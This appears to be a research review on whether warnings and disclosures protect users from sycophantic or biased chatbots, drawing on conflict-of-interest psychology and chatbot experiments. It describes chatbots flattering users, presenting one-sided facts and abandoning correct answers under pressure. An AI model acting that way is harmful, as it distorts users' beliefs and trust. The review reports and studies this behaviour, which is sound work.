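The best-known evidence that people can recognise flattery and still respond to it comes from marketing. In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works*, Chan and Sengupta (2010) showed people a new department store's advertisement that praised their sense of style. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* reports that most participants saw the praise as a way to sell clothes and discounted it. Yet their immediate reactions to the store, which psychologists call implicit attitudes, were more favourable than their considered opinions and better predicted whether they said they would shop there or join the store's club. HKUST's *The Business of Emotion* describes one of the studies, in which the researchers questioned 55 students about the store and then asked about their attitudes and buying intentions again three days later.

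Chan and Sengupta suspected that this happens because people want to feel good about themselves. To test this, they asked some participants to write about a trait they would like to change and others about a trait they valued. Flattery had a stronger effect on the immediate reactions of people who had just criticised themselves than on those of people who had just affirmed themselves. Someone who comes to a chatbot worried about a quarrel may be closer to the self-critical group.

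Nobody in the banner experiment measured immediate reactions, so applying this explanation to chatbots remains a guess. The explanation fits the finding that the banners left people feeling just as understood and validated as before. It fits less well with the finding that warned chatbot users said they were less likely to come back, because people's intentions in the shop studies followed their immediate liking. Chan and Sengupta measured what people thought of the flatterer, whereas the main worry about sycophantic chatbots is what people come to think of themselves.

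Sycophantic chatbots may also persuade people by giving them one-sided information. Rathje and colleagues separated the effects of one-sided information from those of validation in an experiment described in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. One-sided facts accounted for most of the increase in how extreme and certain people's attitudes became, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This is evidence against the idea that influence depends on feeling validated, at least for opinions on public issues. Validation may matter more in a private quarrel, where the chatbot has few facts beyond the user's own account.

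People may also believe the warning but think it applies to someone else, which communication researchers call the third-person effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a general banner may not make people feel personally at risk, much as people ignore health advice when they don't think they will fall ill. They did not test this. Doing so would require asking participants how likely they and other users were to be swayed, or comparing the general banner with one that pointed to a particular reply. The autocomplete studies offer indirect support, because most participants denied that the assistant had affected their thinking. But the third-person effect also involves believing that other people are affected, and Dolan does not mention any question about that.

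For autocomplete, the leading explanation is self-persuasion, in which people change their minds to fit what they have written. Williams-Ceci described three ways this could happen: people might adjust their stated opinion to avoid contradicting their essay, infer their opinion from the essay, or think of one side's arguments more easily after writing them. A warning after the essay would come too late to prevent any of these.

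Comparing the assistant with a list of arguments partly tests self-persuasion. People who wrote with the assistant changed their opinions more than people who only read its arguments, so something about writing with suggestions adds to the arguments' effect. But roughly 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of the suggested words, and their opinions shifted too. They may have put the suggestions into their own words, or reading them in the middle of a thought may have been enough. Williams-Ceci acknowledged that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism.

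In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), warnings reduced AI's influence but barely changed trust, which none of these explanations would lead us to expect. Warnings meant to teach people about AI persuasion reduced its effect on their attitudes and beliefs by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%), and a general warning alone reduced it by 45.9%. Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.83 points on a 100-point scale, which was not statistically significant. The trust question was about generative AI as a whole, so participants may still have lost trust in the particular chatbot they had talked to.

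Warnings can therefore reduce a chatbot's influence, at least when it argues a political case, where both this intervention and the intent disclosure cut persuasion by about half. The claim that warnings cannot reduce influence has better support for chatbots that flatter and assistants that help people write, where users have no opponent to argue with.

### Changing the model instead

If warnings do little about flattery, developers could make models flatter less. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could present several perspectives on a quarrel, or ask questions that help users think it through before offering support. They did not test either idea. Röttger and colleagues, however, tried to correct a writing assistant in a further study with 769 writers.

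The simplest remedy tested was a 113-word instruction that explained the problem and asked the AI not to distort the writer's position. AI help made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme on a 100-point scale without the instruction and 6.2 points more extreme with it. The difference was not statistically significant.

A more elaborate method worked better. The researchers used readers' ratings from the main study to train two models. One predicted how extreme an AI paragraph would seem to readers, and the other used a writer's bullet points to predict how extreme the writer's own paragraph would have seemed. For each task, the AI produced ten candidate paragraphs, and the system chose the one whose predicted extremity best matched the writer's, penalizing exaggeration more heavily than softening. This cut the distortion by more than half, to 3.4 points, without requiring anything of the writers.

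But the writers liked the results less, preferring the AI paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9% without the correction. Choosing more moderate paragraphs also removed about a quarter of the boost that AI gave to writers' apparent confidence and clarity, because readers tend to see extreme writing as confident and clear. Röttger and colleagues expect developers to have little incentive to build less distorting assistants unless someone finds a way around this trade-off.

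## The case that disclosure can make matters worse

Lawmakers may settle for requiring developers to disclose a model's bias if developers have little incentive to reduce it. Pessimists think disclosure can harm users, partly because advisers who have admitted a bias may push their recommendations harder and people may follow advice they distrust. Most of their evidence comes from experiments on human advisers with a conflict of interest, such as a broker who earns commission on the shares she recommends.

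### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had 147 students estimate the value of jars of coins. In each of six rounds, the students acting as advisers examined a jar up close, knowing it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. An experimenter shuffled the suggestions and gave one to each of the other students, the estimators. The estimators then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and wrote their own estimate. The closer they came to the true value, the more they could earn, up to $5.

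Some advisers also earned more when the estimates were accurate, and their estimators knew this. The rest had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimates were too high, up to $5.50 for an estimate more than $5 above the true value. In half of the groups with a conflict, the estimators didn't know about it. In the other half, they saw a note in large bold type just below the suggestion that explained how the adviser earned money. Every adviser also recorded a private best guess and could earn a bonus for its accuracy, so the researchers could measure how much each one exaggerated.

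Cain, in a doctoral dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages. (The rows don't subtract exactly because a few answers were missing.)

| Average | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private guess | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Exaggeration | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
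| Estimator's figure | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and figure | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when estimators knew about the conflict of interest. Their suggestions rose by $4.00, but the gap between the suggestions and the estimators' figures widened by only about $2.50, which was not statistically significant. With disclosure, estimators made larger errors and earned about a fifth less, though the drop in earnings was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

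The jars were worth $18.16 on average, so the average estimate from people who knew about the conflict was almost exactly right. Most people underestimate a jar of coins, and the inflated advice happened to cancel this out. Individual estimates were still worse because they were more scattered, as one would expect if some people discounted the advice heavily and others hardly at all. Discounting could even move someone away from the right answer.

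*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) avoided this problem by using house prices, which people judge better. In the version that Cain's dissertation describes, 261 people took part, and each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers suggested about $204,000 when they had no conflict, $236,000 when they had an undisclosed one and $255,000 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting. This time the estimators discounted advice significantly when the conflict was disclosed, which made their estimates more accurate. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that they still earned less than estimators who did not know about the conflict.

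In both experiments, disclosure changed what advisers wrote as well as how estimators read it, so the results don't show that a warned person does worse than an unwarned person given the same advice.

### Why the advisers exaggerated more

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Under moral licence, advisers normally hold back because they don't want to mislead people, but feel free to serve themselves once the other person has had fair warning. Under strategic exaggeration, advisers expect people to discount what they say, so they exaggerate to compensate.

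The 2011 paper tested each explanation separately. Participants judged misleading advice less unethical when a disclosure came before it, which supports moral licence. The evidence for strategic exaggeration was more mixed. Many advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down because they feared people would dismiss an obvious exaggeration. Loewenstein and colleagues concede that strategic exaggeration doesn't make complete sense on its own, because an adviser with no scruples would have exaggerated as much as possible from the start.

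### Why people followed the advice anyway

To discount advice correctly, people need to know roughly how far the adviser has shifted it, and they can't learn that from a disclosure of how the adviser earns money. Anchoring may also pull their estimates towards the adviser's number, even when they know that number is unreliable.

Cain and Moore tested whether a clear warning prevents anchoring. They asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, first suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. One group read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted their answer to be artificially high, and a second read that the person wanted it artificially low. A third group read that the number was random, and a fourth read only that its source might have been trying to influence them. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings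 made no significant difference.

This experiment is closer than the coin-jar experiment to a chatbot with a banner, because the suggestions stayed the same regardless of the warning. With about 28 students per warning, it could have missed a modest benefit. It is evidence that warnings may fail to help, but not that they do harm.

*The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) provides the clearest evidence that disclosure can harm people who receive the same advice. The figures here come from the researchers' earlier report of the work, *The Limits of Transparency*. Participants chose between two die rolls with different prizes. The better roll was worth more than twice as much on average, and about 92% of people in a pilot test preferred it. Advisers with a conflict of interest won a die roll of their own only if the participant picked the worse one. Among participants whose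 adviser recommended the worse roll, 52% followed the recommendation when they didn't know about the conflict, and 81% did when the adviser disclosed it.

Choosers who received a disclosure trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but felt more pressure to follow the advice. They felt this pressure partly because they didn't want to imply that the adviser was corrupt, and partly because they didn't want to look unhelpful now that both of them knew what the adviser stood to gain. The disclosure led more people to take the worse option, even though a questionnaire about trust would have made it look like a success.

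The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, when the adviser didn't know that the person being advised had seen it, and when that person could change their mind later or decide in private.

### Advisers who can give up the conflict

In the coin-jar experiment, advisers could not refuse their conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, asked what happens when they can. Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and knew exactly how many were filled in. Their partners saw only nine of the dots and won $5 if they guessed within ten of the correct number. Advisers with a conflict won $10 if their partner guessed at least 100 too high.

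When advisers had no choice about the conflict, disclosure again backfired. Advice averaged 29 dots too high without disclosure and 92 too high with it. People who saw the disclosure trusted the advice less but, on average, did not discount it. Their guesses averaged 100 dots too high, compared with 14 for people who saw no disclosure.

When advisers could choose an honest payment scheme instead, 63% accepted the conflict if it would stay secret, but only 33% did if they had to disclose it. The share of partners who guessed within ten dots rose from 14% to 35%. In a larger experiment with 248 pairs, required disclosure reduced acceptance of the conflict from 39% to 16%. Letting advisers decide whether to disclose worked nearly as well, perhaps because partners learned when an adviser had chosen to say nothing. Disclosure helped people here mainly by improving the advice, so they didn't need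 to be good at correcting for bias.

### Feedback, reputation and sanctions

Other researchers have argued that the original experiments left out the pressures that keep real advisers honest. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when people received feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found that disclosure helped when people could punish bad advisers.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and many gave advice outside it. When feedback revealed the range, their partners could see they had lied. In Church and Kuang's experiment, a bad adviser always paid a penalty if the investor asked for one. A doctor who takes money from a drug company, by contrast,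 may sincerely believe the company's drug is best, and her patients can't easily show otherwise.

The reply explains why the successes might not carry over to medicine, but gives no evidence that reputation fails when bias is hard to prove. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2020) tested that case with 72 people, again using jars of coins. Clients rated advisers from one to five stars, and other clients used the ratings to choose an adviser. Advisers earned 75 cents each time a client chose them, plus a 50-cent bonus if the client then picked a particular jar. They showed no bias towards that jar without disclosure, but with disclosure they valued the same jar about 52 cents higher when it carried the bonus.

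That difference is weak evidence, because it was only marginally significant (p = 0.099) once the researchers accounted for each adviser giving many answers. But clients didn't compensate for it. Given the same pair of valuations, they were about ten percentage points more likely to pick the adviser's preferred jar when they knew about the bonus. Deck and Tracy suggest that clients may have wanted to help the adviser earn the bonus, much as in the die-roll experiment.

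Chatbot users may get little of the feedback that disciplined Koch and Schmidt's advisers. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend, for example, will rarely find out whether the answer was fair. In the four experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted to the quality of an AI adviser only when they learned the correct answers. When they didn't, a model that had always been wrong persuaded them as well as one that had always been right.

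### How much of this applies to a chatbot

There is no good reason to think a language model will exaggerate because a website has put a banner above the chat, since the model usually has no information about the banner. The experiments on intent disclosure and sycophancy warnings therefore excluded the exaggeration that caused most of the harm in the coin-jar study. They are good tests of how users respond to a notice, but they can't show how companies would respond to a law requiring one.

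A company could respond to disclosure much as the coin-jar advisers did. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent disclosure cut a campaign chatbot's effect by about half. If the discount stayed the same, the campaign could restore the original effect by making the chatbot twice as persuasive, for instance with more forceful instructions or a better model. This could also happen without anyone planning it. A shop that tested several versions of its chatbot under the same notice and kept whichever sold the most would end up with one that was good at overcoming the notice. This is an argument from incentives, and none of these experiments tested it.

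A company may also feel that the notice fulfills its duty to users. Cain and Banker think the most consequential harm from disclosure may be that it replaces efforts to remove the conflict of interest. For now, though, some AI companies seem to prefer no notice at all. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, O'Donnell quotes the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who suggests that dropping medical disclaimers makes users less worried and increases usage. That is one expert's reading of the companies' motives, but it fits the evidence that a candid notice reduces trust.

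Sah and Loewenstein's results suggest that if the law required notices, some companies would remove the bias so that they had nothing to disclose. This seems most likely for steering, since an operator can delete an instruction to favour a hotel, though it would lose the commission. A company whose model learned sycophancy in training has no such instruction to delete, so it is closer to an adviser who cannot avoid a conflict of interest.

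The pressure to follow distrusted advice probably carries over least from human advisers to chatbots. A chatbot user usually decides in private, can change their mind, and learns of the bias from an on-screen notice, such as a "sponsored" label beside a product, rather than from the adviser. Similar conditions relieved the pressure when the adviser was a person. This is speculation, but the pressure might return if a companion chatbot told a user who was fond of it that it would earn something from their purchase.

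Insufficient discounting applies to AI most readily because it depends only on the user. By itself, it makes a notice less useful but not harmful. When the model's answers stay the same, a notice leaves users worse off only if it also leads them to reject good advice, as the blanket warning did in the earlier worked example, or to relax when they should be checking.

### When an explanation excuses the error

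Research on automation offers some evidence that disclosure can make people less wary. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003), students looked at slides of terrain and decided, with help from an automated aid, whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. They trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

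The same explanation could therefore correct underreliance on a good aid and cause overreliance on a bad one. Likewise, users told that a chatbot flatters people because of how it was trained might see the flattery as a familiar quirk and assume they have already allowed for it. But Dzindolet and colleagues explained occasional errors by an aid with no motive to mislead, so their result may not apply to a model with a consistent bias.

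That step would be easier to accept if people relied more on a chatbot when they felt they understood it. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), Chromik and colleagues found that people who had read explanations of an AI system felt they understood it but were poor at predicting its decisions. This shows that people can overestimate their understanding, but it doesn't show that overestimating it makes them follow bad advice.

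*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) measured whether people followed bad advice, but it studied the effect of a chatbot's warmth rather than people's sense of understanding it. The researchers gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. Participants could check the answers online. They agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm, opening with "Amazing question!" and using emojis. They rated the warm version 5.7 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral version 4.8, so the warmth influenced them even though they noticed it.

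Yazan and colleagues also asked participants how familiar they were with terms about AI and chatbots. People who reported more familiarity were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. This is only a correlation, and general familiarity with AI is different from feeling that one understands a particular chatbot, but the result is some evidence against the idea that knowing more about these systems makes people careless.

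## Do users notice a biased model without being told?

A notice adds little if users can see the bias for themselves. Some clearly can, since people who rated chatbots for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* easily identified the extreme ones, and some ChatGPT users have complained about constant validation. But answering a questionnaire about sycophancy alerts people to it, and complaints come only from people who have noticed the bias. If users notice only crude flattery without prompting, subtler bias is the greater danger and there is more need for notices.

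### Agreement with and without praise

Sycophantic chatbots tend to both take the user's side and praise the user. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied the two behaviors independently. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a GPT-4o chatbot for about six minutes on average. The chatbot opened with a neutral overview and asked for the participant's opinion. An adaptive version then gave only arguments for the participant's side, while a consistent version kept giving both sides. Each version had a complimentary form, full of affirmation and praise, and a neutral, professional form.

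Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, from 1 to 7. Low scores meant it seemed artificial, insincere, or to be pretending in order to please them.

| Manner | Kept giving both sides | Adapted to the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Agreement lowered the complimentary chatbot's average authenticity rating by 0.48 and raised the neutral chatbot's by 0.38. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant (F(1, 217) = 4.58, p = 0.033), but each average has a standard error of about 0.2, so neither change would be clearly distinguishable from chance by itself.

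Sun and Wang also conclude that agreement lowered trust in the complimentary chatbot and raised trust in the neutral one, but their evidence is indirect. People who found the chatbot authentic also tended to trust it, so the researchers estimated how much the differences in authenticity would have changed trust. For trust in the chatbot's competence, the estimate was −0.16 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to −0.01). They don't report average trust in the four groups, or a direct test of whether trust followed the pattern in the table. Praise also gave people a stronger sense of human contact (4.10 against 3.56), which went with higher trust. A chatbot that agreed and flattered may therefore have lost some trust by seeming less authentic but gained some through this sense of contact.

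The check on whether the experiment had worked is better evidence about detection than the main result. Participants rated whether the chatbot had changed its opinions to match theirs, and they saw only a small difference between the two versions. The adaptive version, which dropped half the evidence, averaged 4.58 out of 7, while the consistent version, which kept presenting all of it, averaged 4.01. The researchers had written the instructions to make the contrast as strong as possible.

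Participants' written comments suggest that flattery made the adaptive version's bias easier to notice. Among people whose chatbot both agreed with and flattered them, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man". A 26-year-old man whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone thought it did so because he was "making good points about the future of driverless cars", not because it had been programmed to agree.

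### Mistakes that users blamed on themselves

Questions about self-driving cars are a matter of opinion, so a user can't easily catch the chatbot in an error. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) used a task with right answers. It asked 24 undergraduates, all fairly new to machine learning, to repair two faulty models, each with four planted errors. The students wrote down their guesses about what was wrong, then worked with a chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes. The chatbot for one model went along with their misconceptions, while the chatbot for the other tended to correct them. Nobody told the students that the chatbots differed.

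With the corrective chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the improvement that a full repair would have brought. With the sycophantic one, they achieved 5%, which was indistinguishable from no improvement. The researchers classed 47.4% of the students' work with the sycophantic chatbot as overreliance, compared with 3% with the corrective one. The researchers who classified the work had watched some or all of the sessions, but the repair scores didn't depend on anyone's judgement.

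Students nonetheless rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. When the researchers asked in an interview whether the chatbots had differed, 12 students said they had noticed no difference, and another five mentioned things like formatting, tone or depth of explanation. Only seven described anything resembling sycophancy, such as a chatbot that just validated their ideas. The paper's summary reports that 71% detected no difference, but that figure includes the five who noticed other differences, so it is the share who missed the sycophancy.

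Many students noticed a difference. As a group, they rated the corrective chatbot higher for suggesting alternatives, and thought their model had improved more with it. But several attributed the difference to their own behavior. One thought the work had gone badly because they had asked uninformed questions, and another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because their questions hadn't invited any. The man who credited his good points about driverless cars made the same kind of mistake. When a model reflects its user's views back, the user's own input is an obvious explanation for whatever it says.

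With only 24 students from one university, the 71% could easily be 50% or 85% in a larger group. It is probably too high for everyday use, because these students tried both chatbots within an hour and a half and were then asked about differences. Someone who uses a single chatbot at home has no second one to compare it with, and would probably notice less.

### Seeing bias only in disagreement

Users sometimes call a chatbot biased, but they may be wrong about which chatbot is biased. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. They instructed some chatbots to affirm the participant's view and others to question it. According to PsyPost, the samples were roughly balanced between Democrats and Republicans, and the models included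 GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

People saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, although the researchers had steered both, in opposite directions. A supporter and an opponent of gun control who each talked to the agreeing chatbot would have heard opposite cases, and each would probably have called the chatbot fair. Users seem to have judged bias by how far the chatbot's views were from their own, which would make a sycophantic model look unbiased to everyone.

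The agreeing chatbots made attitudes more extreme mainly by presenting one-sided facts, not by validating users. But in Sun and Wang's experiment, it was praise that made participants suspicious. If both results hold generally, users are watching for the part of sycophancy that changes their opinions less.

Experiments on personal quarrels found similar results. Cheng and colleagues published theirs in *Science* in March 2026, including a third experiment that brought the total to 2,405 people. Participants rated agreeable replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones. In the live chats, they reported 8% more trust in the agreeable chatbot's competence, 9% more trust in its integrity, and a 13% higher likelihood of using it again. Many also described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the 2025 version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues reported that people mentioned objectivity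 about equally often whichever chatbot they had used.

Neither chatbot in the live chats was objective, so the equal mentions of objectivity don't just reflect a failure to spot flattery. The researchers had instructed the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Participants therefore credited both chatbots with objectivity even though each one's verdict was fixed before the chat began. The design also means that the gains in trust are relative to a chatbot that condemned people, and a balanced one might have been trusted more. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval.

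In the political experiments, people saw disagreement as bias, but in the experiments on personal quarrels, they called a disapproving chatbot objective about as often as an agreeable one. This may be partly because Rathje and colleagues asked people to judge the chatbot's bias, while Cheng and colleagues counted words in open comments. The task may matter too. People who debate gun control know the chatbot is arguing for the other side, but someone who asks whether they wronged a friend may expect that an honest answer could go against them.

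### When more sycophancy puts people off

Some experiments have found that users rely less on a sycophantic model. *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), an early one, asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used ordinary ChatGPT, and half used a version instructed to agree with whatever answer they had first given. Participants had to consult the model on the first question and could choose whether to consult it on the other two. Of the 50 people with ordinary ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 with the sycophantic version.

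Carro acknowledges that the sycophancy was highly exaggerated. It also concerned factual questions, and half the participants saw the correct answer after each one. Self-reported trust in the sycophantic version fell significantly among those participants (p = 0.0016) but not among the rest (p = 0.26), which fits the earlier evidence that people judge an AI adviser's quality well only when they get feedback. Carro also excluded 41% of the original participants, some because the sycophantic version had given them accurate answers, so those who remained had seen it at its most blatant.

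*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested a wider range of choices on 1,500 people. The 30 tasks included investing money, forecasting the stock market and deciding how much to give to someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some talked to a chatbot before making a final decision. The default chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. The gap was 59 points for a version instructed to be more sycophantic.

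Users found the more sycophantic version less useful (p < 0.01) and less enjoyable (p < 0.05), and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again (p < 0.10). They must have noticed some difference, though nobody asked them what it was. But when the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, the default chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, while the more sycophantic version far exceeded models on the market, so these users reacted against a level of sycophancy they would rarely encounter.

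Although the default chatbot was sycophantic, participants who leaned in opposite directions made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than those of people who had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would push people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think users learn from the advice while allowing for the amount of sycophancy they are used to. That would mean users calibrate their trust without being told about the bias, but the experiment didn't measure whether they made such an allowance. The advice may instead have contained enough facts and opposing arguments to help people who took it at face value.

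### An accurate model that people trusted less

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found no penalty even for extreme sycophancy. They tested four versions of one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They told the objective version to put accuracy ahead of agreement and gave the default version no special instructions. They told the softly sycophantic version to affirm the user before raising any concerns, and the strongly sycophantic version never to contradict the user.

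The researchers first tested the versions with a simulated user that kept pushing for a wrong answer to questions that often elicit common misconceptions. By the end, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6%, the softly sycophantic version 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. All four scored between 53% and 54% on ordinary test questions without any pressure, so the instructions had changed how readily the model accepted wrong answers under pressure without changing its general knowledge.

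Then 200 people each discussed three political proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 4.26 for the default version and 3.73 for the objective one. After adjusting for people's starting opinions and other differences, the gap was 0.52 points (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.78). The strongly sycophantic version did not differ significantly from the default on trust, respect or satisfaction, but with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a difference of a quarter of a point.

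The participants discussed policies that have no agreed answer and never saw the test scores, so we can't conclude that they preferred a model that was wrong nine times out of ten. Naveed and Fain also varied the models' tone. They told the objective version to be brief and skip unnecessary praise, and the sycophantic versions to be warm, so people may have marked down the objective version for being curt. The study does show that a short conversation about politics gives users little basis for distinguishing a model that keeps a correct answer under pressure from one that abandons it.

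This result seems to conflict with Sun and Wang's finding that agreement plus praise looks insincere, but the two pairs of researchers used different comparisons and asked participants different questions. Sun and Wang compared their flatterer with a chatbot that gave both sides. Naveed and Fain compared theirs with a default that already matched users' stated views 72 to 80% of the time on three sets of questions where 50% would be neutral. Naveed and Fain also asked whether users "trusted the information and reasoning" the chatbot gave, and someone can agree with that while suspecting the chatbot of trying to please.

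Differences in what sycophancy is compared with also explain much of the disagreement over whether people like it. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people chose a sycophantic chatbot over one that opposed them. Compared with an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one won no more approval in Naveed and Fain's study and less in Conlon and Schwardmann's. Users seem to dislike opposition more than they want extra agreement, and today's default models may already be about as agreeable as most people want.

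### Does noticing help?

Users who notice a bias should in principle be better able to resist it. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, looked for this effect in 299 Democrats and Republicans. Participants talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5-turbo in two tasks, one on obscure political topics and the other on how a city should divide its spare money. Members of both parties moved towards the biased model's side. For example, Democrats who used the conservative version gave veterans' services 5.5 percentage points more of the budget and education 5.7 points less.

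People who recognised that the model was biased were swayed about as much as those who didn't. Fisher and colleagues point out that this evidence is only correlational, because they could not assign people to notice the bias. Some participants may have noticed it because their chatbot was especially blatant, and more blatant bias may also have had a stronger influence, which would hide any benefit from noticing. The researchers asked about the chatbot only after both tasks, so others may have recognised the bias too late to act on it. The model is also several generations old. People might find bias harder to see in a more fluent model, or might have since learned to expect it.

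In Carro's experiment, 16 people who never saw the correct answers followed the sycophantic version of the chatbot on all three questions, and 15 of them said afterwards that it was neither reliable nor accurate. Twelve said this was because it kept agreeing with them. This doesn't necessarily show that they relied on a chatbot they distrusted, because it was repeating answers they had already given. Someone who ignored it and kept their own answer would also have appeared to follow it.

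Better evidence comes from an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. The reply was randomly given either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Taking their side raised trust in the adviser's integrity, but the gain was about 0.6 points smaller when the style was warm, which would cancel nearly all of it. This matches Sun and Wang's pattern, this time for trust itself, though the result was only just significant. Style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

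Experience with AI is more consistently linked to better outcomes than noticing bias is. Among Bo and colleagues' students, sycophancy did much less damage to the beliefs of frequent chatbot users, although they were no more likely to notice it. Conlon and Schwardmann found that AI advice pulled people who used AI at least weekly further from their initial leanings than it pulled less frequent users. In Fisher and colleagues' study, the partisan models had slightly less effect on people who said they knew more about AI. All three results are correlational, and the first comes from very few people. Regular users may develop useful habits without identifying a particular reply as biased. For example, two of Bo and colleagues' students said that they always ask chatbots for alternatives or for the drawbacks of their ideas.

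### Is a conspicuous bias safer?

A conspicuous bias is probably safer in one respect, because people may stop using the model. Carro's participants abandoned an absurdly agreeable chatbot, and Conlon and Schwardmann's rated theirs less useful. A company that wants to keep customers therefore has some reason to avoid extreme sycophancy. Simulations described in the next section also suggest that extreme sycophancy is easier to detect.

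Little evidence suggests that a conspicuous bias is less harmful within a conversation. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, users rated the more sycophantic chatbot lower, but its advice still moved them less from their initial leanings than the default's, so their low opinion of it did not fully offset its extra slant.

Relying on users to notice bias could make hidden bias more common. Users complain about praise, so a developer who responds to complaints may remove the praise but leave the one-sided arguments. In Sun and Wang's experiment, 73% of people whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone kept or strengthened their original view, compared with 68% when it also flattered them and 57 to 60% when it gave both sides. The researchers report no test of these differences, so they are only weak evidence that neutral agreement entrenches opinions most. Other biases, such as a shopping assistant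 quietly favouring a sponsor, depend even less on flattery.

Tone is also a poor guide to accuracy. Some of the students Bo and colleagues studied said they treat an upbeat, agreeable manner as a warning that the answer may be wrong. Someone with that habit would reject good advice from a friendly model and accept bad advice from a dry one. To tell good advice from bad, a user needs to know what the model left out, which a conversation with a single chatbot rarely reveals.

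## Could a perfectly rational user correct for a known bias?

A user who can't see what a chatbot left out might still correct for it if she knows how the chatbot chooses what to tell her. When people fail to do this, as many who saw the sycophancy banner seem to have, the cause may be a human weakness, such as enjoying flattery too much to doubt it, and better warnings or training might help. But a warning may also contain too little information for anyone to correct for the bias, however well they reason.

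To separate these possibilities, researchers replace the human with an ideal user who follows Bayes' rule. The rule gives the right change in belief after each piece of evidence, based on how likely that evidence would be if the belief were true and if it were false.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to study people who become sure of outlandish beliefs during long chatbot conversations. One of them, an accountant named Eugene Torres, came to believe within weeks that he was living in a false universe. He eventually suspected that his chatbot was flattering him, but he kept spiralling. The researchers asked whether an ideal reasoner would have escaped the spiral.

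### One round of conversation

Their simulated user is unsure about a hypothesis, such as "vaccines are safe", which is in fact true. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion. She picks it at random in line with her belief, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time and voices doubt the rest of the time.
2. The chatbot privately collects two facts. Each is either a 1, which supports the hypothesis, or a 0, which counts against it. The chatbot doesn't know whether the hypothesis is true.
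3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it gives whichever report best supports the opinion the user has just voiced. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.
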